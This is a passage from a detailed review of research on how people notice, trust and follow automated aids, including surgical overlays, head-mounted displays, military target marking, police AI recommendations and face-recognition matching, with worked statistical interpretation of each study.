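| Dixon and colleagues, 2013 | Screw | 7 of 17 | Not tested | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon and colleagues, 2013 | Displaced optic nerve | 7 of 17 | Not tested | 0 of 15 |
| Dixon's group, 2014 | Screw | Not tested | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Dixon's group, 2014 | Displaced optic nerve | Not tested | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
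| Marcus and colleagues, 2015 | Surgical clip | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 30 |

In the experiment by Marcus and colleagues, most of the drop in noticing came with guidance of any kind. Noticing fell from 90% without guidance to 40% with guidance on a separate screen, and averaged 33% across the three overlays. A hospital that moved its guidance from an overlay to a second monitor might therefore prevent only a small part of the drop. The 2014 experiment suggests a larger effect of placement, with 60% noticing the screw with the guidance on a second monitor and 32% with an overlay, but a gap that size could just about be due to chance. Together, the experiments give fairly strong evidence that steering by guidance reduces noticing, and weaker evidence that drawing the guidance over the picture reduces it further.

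The results for the individual overlays are weaker still. Two of ten people noticed the clip with the solid picture, compared with four of ten for each of the other two overlays. A difference of two people is a weak reason to prefer a wire mesh.

### The overlay or the workload?

A fourth experiment found no significant effect of an overlay on noticing. In 2015, Hughes-Hallett and colleagues showed 73 surgeons and surgical residents a video of an operation with no overlay, a wireframe overlay or a solid overlay. A swab was visible at the edge of the picture and a suture in the centre. While watching, 39 participants counted the movements of two surgical instruments, and the other 34 had no task. Of the 49 people who saw an overlay, 12 noticed the swab, compared with 7 of the 24 who saw none. About 90% of each group noticed the suture.

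The counting task had a much larger effect. Only 3 of the 39 people who counted noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who only watched. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues therefore proposed that mental load explained the earlier results. Participants in Dixon's experiments who used guidance had to keep a tracked probe within a camera's line of sight while steering, and this could have distracted them from the screw.

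The explanation is plausible, and it fits the drop that Marcus and colleagues found with a separate screen. But the video experiment is a weak test of whether overlays are harmless, because its participants had no use for the overlay. They were counting instrument movements or just watching, whereas Dixon's participants needed the outlines to find their way. The result suggests that graphics on a picture do not hide much by themselves, but it provides little evidence about surgeons who rely on those graphics to decide where to move next.

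The results also don't rule out a real effect, since they are compatible with an overlay lowering the rate at which people noticed the swab by about 26 percentage points or raising it by about 17. Among the people who were counting, so few noticed the swab that an overlay could hardly have lowered the number further. Hults and colleagues call for experiments that separate the two explanations. Researchers would need to give surgeons a task for which they use the guidance, and vary its placement and the mental load independently.

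If load is the main cause, designers could reduce the problem without removing the overlay, for instance with a tracking system that needs no attention from the surgeon. If attention to the graphics is the main cause, easier equipment would help less, and surgeons might do better to switch the overlay off once they reach the target.

### How much one surprise can show

Hults and colleagues set three conditions for a test of inattentional blindness. The object must be entirely unexpected, people must be able to do their main task without noticing it, and the researchers must measure noticing directly, for example by asking. All four experiments with surgical overlays fall short in some way. Dixon's group and Hughes-Hallett and colleagues each used two surprise objects, so someone who spotted one may have started looking for others. Neither group reported which object people noticed first.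 Marcus and colleagues used a single object but did not explain how they decided whether a participant had noticed it.

Two objects also give people two chances to notice something. If half of surgeons would notice a screw and half would notice a stray wire, as many as three-quarters might notice at least one when both are present. This makes it harder to estimate how common inattentional blindness is, but it matters less when comparing the displays, because both groups faced the same two objects.

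Dixon's 2013 figures also show no sign that spotting one object helped people find the other. With the ordinary picture, seven people noticed the screw, seven noticed the nerve and 12 noticed at least one, so only two noticed both. About three would have noticed both if noticing one had no effect on noticing the other. The group is too small for this to be more than a hint, but the main doubt about the experiment is which kind of attention failed, not whether the overlay group missed more.

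Small samples are a particular problem because these experiments depend on surprise. Once people have been asked about a gorilla, they will look for gorillas, so each participant provides only one yes-or-no answer, however long the experiment lasts. If two of ten people notice an object, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. An experiment would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of telling a true rate of 40% from one of 20%, and Marcus and colleagues had ten. There are also few experiments to pool. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) combined comparisons of overlaid and separate displays, but only 17 studies met its criteria.

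How often people notice one unexpected object is also a poor guide to how often they will notice another. In the video experiment, about 90% of participants noticed the suture in the centre and 26% noticed the swab at the edge. Among Dixon's participants, 41% of those without an overlay noticed the displaced optic nerve in 2013, but none of those with a second monitor did in 2014, possibly because it stood out less. No single percentage can therefore describe how often surgeons using an overlay miss something unexpected. The experiments can show whether a display makes a particular object harder to notice, but researchers would need to test several different objects to show how general the effect is.

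The settings also limit the conclusions. A person steering an endoscope to a target in a cadaver has no patient to protect and no colleague who might point out the screw. Surgeons in real operations also have some reason to watch for trouble, so many of the things they miss are rare rather than wholly unexpected. Hults and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between a clean test of inattentional blindness, such as a gorilla in a scan, and a test closer to the errors that harm patients, such as a missed tumour.

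An overlay that greatly reduces noticing can still do more good than harm if dangerous surprises are rare enough. In the 2013 experiment, the share of people noticing at least one object fell from 71% to 7%, a drop of 64 percentage points. Suppose one operation in 1,000 contains a dangerous surprise and the overlay reduces noticing by the same amount. It would then lead to about 0.64 more missed dangers per 1,000 operations, and would be worth using if its greater accuracy prevented more than 0.64 injuries of similar severity. If one operation in 100 contained such a surprise, the overlay would have to prevent more than 6.4 injuries per 1,000. To make this comparison, hospitals would need to know how often surprises occur and how often somebody else in the room catches them.

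### Displays worn on the head

Head-mounted displays could reduce a different attention problem. Anaesthetists have to watch a patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure while doing other work, sometimes where they can't easily see the monitor. A display in front of the eye keeps the readings in view, but cockpit research suggested that it might also worsen inattentional blindness. Liu, Jenkins and colleagues (2009), in *Monitoring with head-mounted displays*, investigated this in a full-scale simulator and a simpler trainer.

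In that work, anaesthetists took 60 seconds longer to notice that the breathing trace had slowed when they wore the display than when they used a conventional monitor, even though the trace was in view. A partial replication in 2013 found that people wearing the display noticed every kind of change faster. It also suggested that a slowing trace might be relatively harder to notice on such a display than a quickening one. The earlier delay may therefore have reflected the particular change the researchers chose, and it is weak evidence against head-mounted displays in general.

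In *Monitoring with head-mounted displays in general anesthesia*, Liu, Jenkins and colleagues (2010) then tested the display in real operations. Six anaesthetists each anaesthetised six patients for bladder examinations, alternating between standard monitoring alone and standard monitoring plus the display. They spent more time watching the patient and the surgical field when they wore the display, according to HealthDay's *Head-Mounted Device May Be Helpful for Anesthesiologists*. This is probably a benefit, but time spent looking is an imperfect measure of noticing, since radiologists looked straight at the gorilla and still missed it.

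Cole and Hughey (2022) measured noticing more directly in a randomised trial, *Use of a head-mounted patient display in a task driven anaesthesia simulator*. In the trial, 39 anaesthesia providers carried out procedures under time pressure while monitoring a simulated patient. Those with the head-mounted display recognised abnormal changes in the patient's condition in 38% less time and missed 78% fewer of them. Both groups took about the same time to complete the procedures. Because the trial was small, the 78% estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 31% to 94%.

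A wearable display can also help people notice events in the scene itself. In *A Wearable Navigation Display can Improve Attentiveness to the Surgical Field* (2016), 12 people without surgical training positioned a tool on a plastic thigh bone, guided by a monitor 1.5 metres away or by a small display worn near the eye. They also had to press a button whenever lights on the bone came on. They responded in an average of 3.78 seconds with the monitor and 2.24 seconds with a display directly in front of one eye. They placed the tool slightly less accurately with the wearable display, by about 0.1 millimetres and half a degree.

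Surgeons working through small cuts could also view the endoscopic picture on a head-mounted display instead of a monitor. In *Effects of Optical See-Through Head-Mounted Display Use on Performance and Situation Awareness*, Fu and Cavuoto (2023) tested this with 24 medical students, who stitched for an hour in each of three sessions while watching a simulated patient's vital signs. The picture and the vital signs were both on a head-mounted display, both on monitors, or split between the two. The patient could develop heavy bleeding or a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest presses on the lungs and heart.

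The students responded fastest to the pneumothorax when they had everything on the head-mounted display, and were least likely to notice it when they had everything on monitors. For the bleeding, there was no significant difference between the arrangements. Stitching was worse with the split arrangement than with monitors, while the fully head-mounted arrangement did not differ significantly from either. The display's effect therefore depended on the event and on how the display was used.

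These experiments look more favourable than those with the screw and the clip, but they tested a different ability. The anaesthetists and students knew that the patient might deteriorate, and the people working on the plastic bone knew that the lights would come on. Head-mounted displays helped people divide their attention between things they were already watching for. The mostly favourable results are consistent with Fadden and colleagues' finding in aviation that head-up displays made pilots worse at noticing events only when the events were entirely unexpected. The results do not show that a surgeon wearing a head-mounted display would notice a forgotten swab.

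### Whether experience protects people

Dixon's group found no difference between surgeons and trainees in either experiment, but the groups were too small to settle whether experience helps people notice surprises. It might, because an experienced surgeon needs less attention to steer an endoscope. Other studies have had mixed results. Hults and colleagues describe a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees missed a gun in plain view on a car's dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. But when shown a video of an operation, 83% of medical students noticed that the patient's head moved, compared with 42% of qualified anaesthetists. Among 50 radiologists looking for growths in the lungs, 33 failed to report a large breast mass, and those with more years of experience did no better.

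One possible explanation is that experience changes what people look for. Police officers have good reason to look for guns, so an experienced officer may not find one on a dashboard entirely unexpected. An anaesthetist who has learned to concentrate on the heart and lungs may pay less attention to the head than a student who doesn't yet know where to look. If so, experience with an overlay could help surgeons notice the dangers they have learned to associate with it, without helping them notice anything else.

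Selecting attentive people may not help either. A meta-analysis of 74 groups of participants found little connection between standard measures of cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects. Hults and colleagues suggest a further check by someone with different expectations or a different task. In an operation guided by an overlay, a colleague who does not have to steer could do this by watching the endoscopic image without the overlay.

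## Cue reliability: how marked targets change threat decisions

Aided target recognition is software that detects and marks possible targets or threats in a soldier's view. It can raise a false alarm by marking a farmhouse as a tank, or miss a tank by leaving it unmarked. The soldier therefore has to judge both whether a marked object is a target and whether the unmarked ground is safe. Many experiments on target marking vary how often the marks are right, which the experiments with surgical overlays did not do.

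Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, asked eight military personnel and eight civilians to find tanks, soldiers and land mines hidden in hilly terrain in a room-sized virtual environment. For half of the targets, an arrow pointed to the target and became an aiming mark once it was in view. Sometimes the terrain also contained a nuclear device, and participants knew that reporting it was their top priority. The arrow helped them find the targets it pointed to but caused attentional tunnelling, drawing their attention away from the device.

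Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, then varied the cue's reliability. Sixteen military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets with a cue that was right either 100% or 75% of the time. The less reliable cue helped them less with the targets they expected but also caused less tunnelling, perhaps because its errors gave them a reason to keep looking elsewhere. If so, making a cue more reliable will help soldiers find the targets it marks but could make them worse at finding unmarked ones.

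The way a display presents the cue also matters. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared cues on a helmet-mounted display with cues on a handheld one. When the helmet-mounted display showed little else, it helped people find cued targets, even if the cue was imprecise, but not uncued ones. When it also showed irrelevant information, targets were harder to find than with the handheld display because of the clutter.

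### How often people follow a wrong cue

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, tested cues on a see-through headset. Each of 56 students studied a picture of an object made of toy bricks for five seconds, then looked for it among 48 objects around a room. The headset showed an arrow pointing to the object, a small map with the object highlighted, a picture of the object that stayed in view, or no cue. For half of the students, in 17% of the cued trials, a lookalike had replaced the object and the arrow or map led to the lookalike, so the right response was to report that the object was absent. The students knew that the cues might be wrong.

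With the arrow, these students were right on 89% of trials when the cue was correct and 13% when it was wrong. With the picture, they were right on 80% of trials when the cue was correct and 43% when it was wrong. Without a cue, they were right on about 65%. Students took an average of 41 seconds when they correctly rejected a wrong arrow, but only 11 seconds when they got the trial wrong. They were much slower with the picture than with the arrow, probably because they compared the picture with the objects in the room.

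These figures give an overall accuracy of about 76% with the arrow and 74% with the picture. If students behaved the same way at other error rates, the picture would be more accurate than the arrow once cues were wrong more than about 23% of the time. Despite its speed, the arrow would be less accurate than no cue at all once it was wrong about a third of the time.

In three later experiments in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024), people again followed wrong cues. They showed only a trend towards missing an important target that no cue marked, so the evidence for tunnelling is less consistent than the evidence that people follow wrong cues.

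### False alarms and misses

An aid also gives its user information when it gives no alert. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an aid gives an alert, from reliance, the tendency not to act when it gives none. This sense of reliance is narrower than the one in "over-reliance", and "trusting silence" is a plainer name for it.

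Ideally, soldiers would act on alerts more or less readily depending on the share of alerts that are right, and would trust the absence of an alert depending on how often the aid has missed a target. If a display marks many houses as tanks but never misses a tank, the soldier should check every mark and ignore everything unmarked.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that people do not keep compliance and reliance completely separate. They asked 32 students to steady a drifting ball with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which showed a failure on 40 of 80 trials. The students had no aid, a perfect aid, one that gave many false alarms or one that missed most failures, and they knew which kind of error to expect.

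The table shows how well each group distinguished failures from normal readings. The measure, called sensitivity or d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing scores zero, and a 95% hit rate with a 5% false alarm rate scores about 3.3.

| Aid | Failures announced (of 40) | False alarms (of 40) | Students' sensitivity |
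|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 2.61 |

Both imperfect aids were right on 48 of the 80 trials, but students did worse with the one prone to false alarms. They agreed with 35% of its false alarms, whereas students with the miss-prone aid overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed. Although the false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, students using it steadied the ball less well when it was silent than students with the perfect aid did, which suggests that they were still checking the gauge.

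Misses can still do harm. When an aid misses 80% of failures, its users do the job themselves, especially if they know about the problem. The aid in Skitka's flight simulation missed only six of 100 events, and students overlooked about 40% of those six. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people are less alert, and so overlook more of what the aid misses, when misses are rare.

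### Tanks, houses and six levels of reliability

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, compared false alarms and misses in a task closer to a soldier's. They recruited 184 people and analysed results from 140 (83 students and 57 online workers). Participants searched flat computer pictures of grassland and clicked on every tank they could find. Tank icons marked possible targets.

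The researchers randomly assigned each person to one type of error. In the miss group, some tanks had no icon. In the false-alarm group, every tank had an icon, but so did some houses. Everyone searched scenes at six levels of icon reliability (25%, 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 100%) and some scenes with no icons.

People in the false-alarm group were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those in the miss group, even though an icon marked every tank they were looking for. They were also twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. Even a fairly small number of false alarms made them miss more tanks than they did with no icons. Leaving some tanks unmarked never made people perform significantly worse than having no icons. False alarms did the most harm with distant tanks, which were harder to check by eye.

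Trust ratings were similar in the two groups at each level of reliability, despite the large difference in performance. On average, neither group trusted the icons more than they trusted themselves. An army that asked soldiers how much they trusted a display might therefore not discover that the display was making them miss targets.

Monfort and colleagues suggest that people gave up when a scene had many false alarms. As false alarms became more common, people spent less time on each scene and clicked on more of the wrongly marked houses. This is the opposite of the "cry wolf" effect, in which people learn to ignore an aid that is often wrong. In the miss group, people searched for longer as more icons disappeared, and they reported more mental fatigue.

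However, the number of tanks could also explain these results. Each level of reliability had 36 objects that were marked or could have been marked. In the miss group, all 36 were tanks. In the false-alarm group, houses replaced tanks as reliability fell, so at 25% there were nine tanks and 27 marked houses. People with fewer tanks to click on would finish sooner even if they searched just as carefully, and people often miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The experiment therefore shows that scenes full of false marks are hard to search, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the marks.

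The participants were also not soldiers, did not wear a display and faced no penalty for clicking on a house. Monfort and colleagues acknowledge that soldiers would be more motivated, though they expect the extra effort to be hard to sustain on a long watch. They cite earlier experiments in which misses and false alarms did similar harm, so false alarms may not be worse in every task.

The finding matters most for displays that let soldiers adjust the software's sensitivity. A soldier who fears missing a tank has reason to increase it, but if most of the extra marks are false, the soldier may miss more tanks as a result. Monfort and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the setting, training soldiers, or both.

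### Shoot or let pass

Once soldiers have found a possible target, they have to decide whether it is hostile. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Gardony and colleagues (2022) studied this decision in virtual reality and analysed results from 40 US soldiers, all men. Each soldier guarded a checkpoint while a figure in camouflage walked towards it among civilians. The soldier had to shoot the figure if it wore the enemy pattern and let it pass if it wore the friendly one. Some figures wore a pure pattern, and others wore a blend made up of 65% or 51% of one pattern and the rest of the other.

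Each soldier completed 24 trials with a yellow box around the figure, 24 with a soft yellow glow and 24 with no marking. The software wrongly marked three or four of the civilians in view at any time. At the same time, the soldiers had to press a button if a civilian appeared in a nearby window.

The soldiers misjudged 6.6% of figures with a pure pattern, 12.2% of those with a 65% blend and half of those with a 51% blend, which is no better than guessing. Marking the figure with the box or the glow made no clear difference to these errors. It also made no significant difference to how soon soldiers first looked at the figure. Overall, they noticed the civilian in the window about equally often with or without marking. The soldiers found the glow more frustrating than no marking, and it may have made them slightly worse at noticing a civilian who appeared while they were looking at the figure.

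These results are only weak evidence that marks have no effect on such decisions. The marks did not show whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, so they could help only by drawing attention to it sooner. Even that help was limited, because the figure always came from one of four places. The false alarms were also easy to dismiss, because the civilians wore no camouflage and the researchers had told the soldiers to ignore any civilian the software marked.

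The test for tunnelling was also too easy. A civilian appeared in one of the same four windows on about 80% of trials and kept moving, and soldiers reported 87.5% of these civilians. Soldiers were watching for two things they expected, so the test didn't show whether they would notice something unexpected.

The experiment is more informative about whether a box makes a figure look threatening. If it did, soldiers should have shot friendly figures more often when the software marked them, but there was no clear sign of this.

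Marks can influence threat decisions when they hint at identity. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) gave 28 soldiers an aid that, in some conditions, was more likely to detect hostile people than friendly ones, or the reverse. The aid improved detection. According to Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands said that participants who knew about this tendency were more likely to identify targets in line with it. This may be sensible, because a mark from an aid that mostly detects enemies is some evidence that the person is an enemy.

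### A live estimate of threat

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, gave soldiers explicit information about identity at a similar checkpoint and analysed results from 29 soldiers. One version of the display showed only a box round the figure. The other two added an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, shown either as a bar that filled or as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached. To encourage quick decisions, the researchers added points and a small chance that the enemy would shoot first.

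The estimate had little effect on the overall error rate, but it seemed to change which errors soldiers made about distant figures. The table gives the researchers' estimates for figures with a pure camouflage pattern. Answering "enemy" for a friendly figure or "friendly" for an enemy is an error.

| Figure's starting distance | Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
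|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | Box only | 10% | 34% |
| 50 metres | Box and bar | 10% | 27% |
| 50 metres | Box and dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 metres | Box only | 18% | 38% |
| 75 metres | Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| 75 metres | Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

With only the box, soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy", so those answers were wrong less often than their "friendly" answers. With the live estimate, they kept this caution for nearer figures but lost it for distant ones.

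For distant figures with the bar, the paper estimates that 39% of "enemy" answers were wrong, but its plausible range of 1% to 22% does not contain that estimate. The range is probably the mistake, because the paper also reports no difference between the two kinds of answer, and that is correct only if both error rates are about 39%. The result with the dots does not have this problem.

The estimates imply that, with only the box, soldiers shot about 10% of the distant friendly figures and let about 55% of the distant enemies pass. With the dots, they shot about 29% of the friendly figures and let about 42% of the enemies pass. Because half of the figures were enemies, the total error rate was about a third in both cases. The dots shifted the balance of errors from letting enemies through towards shooting friends, without making soldiers more accurate overall.

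The size of this shift is very uncertain because there were so few soldiers. The plausible range for wrong "enemy" answers about distant figures is 6% to 34% with only the box, which overlaps with the range of 20% to 47% with the dots. The data don't quite rule out that the soldiers showed no caution about distant figures in the first place.

Gardony and colleagues think the soldiers' caution came from military training and that the soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could not see the figure well. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred trust from the soldiers' answers. The moving bar or dots might also have distracted soldiers from the camouflage. Response times might have helped distinguish these explanations, but a programming error made them unusable.

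If the soldiers did rely on the estimate, they did so when it was least accurate. They answered after an average of 3.3 seconds, before a distant figure had come close. Relying on the estimate would have been reasonable only if it was more accurate than their own eyesight at that distance.

### When threats are rare

Half of the camouflaged figures in Gardony's experiments were enemies, but most people at a real checkpoint are harmless. As with police face recognition, most flags can therefore be wrong even when the software rarely errs. Suppose a display scans 1,000 people, five of whom are armed. It flags 90% of the armed people and 5% of the others:

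- Correct flags: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- False alarms: 995 × 0.05 = 49.75
- Share of flags that are right: 4.5 / (4.5 + 49.75) = 8.3%

The display flags about 54 of the 1,000 people, and about 11 of every 12 people it flags are unarmed. The maker could still truthfully call it 95% accurate, because it classifies about 950 of the 1,000 people correctly.

A flag is still useful because it raises the chance that a person is armed from 0.5% to 8.3%, enough to justify a closer look. But at 8.3%, acting against someone is the better choice only if failing to act against an armed person is more than 11 times as bad as acting against an unarmed one. Asking a few questions may well meet that condition, but it is hard to see how shooting could.

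The person wearing the display therefore has to treat each flag as a prompt to look, then judge the flagged person on other evidence, and that judgment has to be very accurate. If wearers agreed with 93% of correct flags and 35% of false ones, as the students did with alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid, they would confirm about four armed people and 17 unarmed people as threats. Most of the people they confirmed would be armed only if they wrongly confirmed fewer than about one in 12 of the false flags.

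Real wearers might be more sceptical than those students, because 56% of the students' alerts were right. Even in Monfort and colleagues' worst condition, 25% of the marks were right. It is therefore uncertain whether people who see 11 false flags for every correct one would check each flag carefully, start to ignore them all or confirm too many.

Checking flags also takes attention away from everyone else. At ten seconds per flag, the wearer would spend nine minutes checking 54 people, nearly all of them harmless, while others walked past. About one in ten armed people would have no flag, so the wearer would also need to keep watching the rest of the crowd. That would be hard to sustain, because only about one in 1,900 unflagged people is armed.

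If a higher threshold made the display flag 70% of armed people and 1% of the others, it would produce only about 13 flags per 1,000 people, and 26% of those flags would be correct. But the display would miss an average of 1.5 of the five armed people instead of 0.5, and the wearer would have to find them unaided.

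## Police officers and advice that fits or contradicts their own judgement

A police officer often has a view of a case before any software offers one, whereas a soldier at a checkpoint usually knows nothing about the people approaching it. An officer who has patrolled a district for ten years has ideas about where burglars go, and will weigh advice to try a different street against those ideas. Selective acceptance means following advice that matches what one already thinks and rejecting advice that does not. Automation bias, by contrast, predicts that the officer will follow advice even when it contradicts the officer's own view.

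An officer who accepted advice only when it matched their own judgement would make the same decisions with the software as without it, though perhaps with more confidence. Suppose an officer picks the right one of two escape routes 70% of the time and the software picks it 80% of the time. The officer will be right 70% of the time by ignoring contradictory advice and 80% by always following the software.

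With the same numbers, it is reasonable to trust matching advice more. The officer and the software agree in 62% of cases (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), and the software is right in 90% of those (0.56 / 0.62). When they disagree, the software is right in only 63% of cases (0.24 / 0.38). The officer should therefore trust contradictory advice less but still follow it, and lower trust alone is not evidence of bias.

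### Choosing where to intercept a suspect

In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen compared the two predictions in an online experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and, for each, chose one of two places to wait for the fleeing offenders. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places.

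The researchers interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place most would prefer. The officers said that cash machine robbers usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so a place near the motorway matched their professional judgement. The system recommended the preferred place in some cases and the other place in the rest. Sometimes it added a one-sentence explanation, for example that the suspects could not then escape into the neighbouring town.

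The officers gave 294 responses in total. The table shows their average trust in the recommendation, on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (complete).

| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Contradicted it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted recommendations that matched their own judgement more than those that contradicted it, by about 0.38 points (plausible range 0.13 to 0.62). But their trust in contradictory recommendations was still above the midpoint of the scale, so the paper's claim that officers "only trust" advice that confirms their view is overstated. Part of the gap may reflect differences between the groups. Without explanations, the officers who received matching advice had more general trust in technology than those who received contradictory advice (5.60 against 5.03). With explanations, the two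 groups had similar general trust, and the gap in the table is only 0.27 points.

The evidence about officers' actions is weaker than the evidence about their trust. Selten and colleagues report that officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but not how often officers followed recommendations that fit their own judgement or those that contradicted it. In their statistical model, a 0.38-point difference in trust corresponds to a difference of only about two percentage points in the likelihood of following a recommendation.

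The model's figures also imply that officers followed about 170 of the 294 recommendations. Only 132 recommendations matched the usual judgement, so officers must have followed at least 38 of the 162 contradictory ones, or nearly a quarter. Some of these officers may have preferred the recommended place anyway. When officers rated out of seven how well the recommendations fitted their own judgement, the contradictory ones scored only about one point lower on average than the matching ones. The researchers had asked another group to choose without advice, which could have shown how many officers would have picked each place anyway. They left this group out of the analysis because it could not be used to test the hypotheses they had registered in advance.

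Explanations had no detectable effect on trust, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful one. The best estimate is an increase of 0.13 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of 0.13 to an increase of 0.40. The upper end is about as large as the effect of advice matching the officer's judgement.

The scenarios also had no objectively right answer, so the experiment can't measure whether officers relied on the system too much or too little. The officers had no previous experience with the system. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias mainly occurs in fields that have long used highly reliable systems, and they call for research on repeated use. An officer who has seen a system get 50 escape routes right has much more reason to accept its next surprising suggestion than one using it for the first time.

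An employer's rules can also affect whether officers follow advice. In case studies that Selten and colleagues cite, Dutch police treated crime-prediction software as a "helping hand", while German officers could not depart as easily from a similar system's advice.

If selective acceptance is common in policing, officers will catch some of a system's errors but miss the ones that match their own. For example, software trained on past arrests may send patrols to a neighbourhood that officers already suspect too much, and they will see no reason to object. They would resist a better system more if it sent them elsewhere.

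### Advice that matches a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a prejudice. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants imagined sitting on a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 for future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that human consultants had, but both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

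Most people went against the score. In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, 11.5% of those given the algorithm's scores dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 11.9% of those given the consultants' scores. The second experiment, with 904 citizens, also found no significant difference.

These results are evidence against the idea that people automatically prefer a computer's advice to a person's, but they are a limited test of automation bias. Participants could already see both pieces of evidence, so they had no searching or checking to skip. In Skitka's flight simulation, where checking took effort, people followed wrong directions much more often.

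The second and third experiments also varied the name of the lowest-scoring teacher. The third repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, including some who worked for the police. The table shows how many participants of Dutch descent dismissed that teacher.

| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch-sounding name | Moroccan-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
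| Citizens | Human consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants | Human consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Overall, citizens were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name (12.3% against 8.6%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about 8% of such experiments. Most of the gap came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the gap was only one percentage point, so the experiment provides little direct evidence that people accept a computer's advice selectively. However, the difference between the consultant and algorithm results could also be due to chance.

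The civil servants, by contrast, acted on the low score less often when the name sounded Moroccan. They were also less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants were. The survey took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of government use of algorithms.

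Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, because those who did not know that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm and the consultants about equally often. But the civil servants may also have wanted to look fair in a survey by a panel with links to the government, so we can't tell from the experiment whether their judgement had changed lastingly.

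Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Megan Stevenson's study of court records from Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. More defendants went free at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low-risk score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. This fits selective acceptance, although court records can't fully rule out other differences between the cases.

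### Confirming a face

Selective acceptance protects people from bad advice only if they already have a view. Officers have opinions about escape routes, but they usually have none about whether a passing stranger is on a watchlist. With face recognition, the suspicion comes from the software, and the officer has to confirm or reject it by comparing two faces.

People are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces even without software. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with people who were present. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else, and in a further comparison they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but neither length of experience nor training explained why.

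Matching faces gets harder when software picks the candidates. Police investigators often search a database with a picture of a suspect, and the software returns a list of the people who look most similar. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on such lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners beat both groups by about 20 percentage points.

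A large database makes convincing lookalikes easy to find. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 resembles a suspect closely enough to fool a careful observer. A detective who picks someone at random will almost never find one, but a database of ten million people contains about 100, and good face recognition software puts them near the top of its list of matches. If the real suspect is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, and the first few may look very much like the suspect.

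A suggested answer also changes how people judge faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces with on-screen labels from a fictitious algorithm. The labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. People were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even when the researchers told them to ignore the labels.

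Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were, and told some of them that a computer or a person had already judged each pair. Labelling a pair as a match made volunteers rate the faces as more similar. The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling a pair a match, but did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones.

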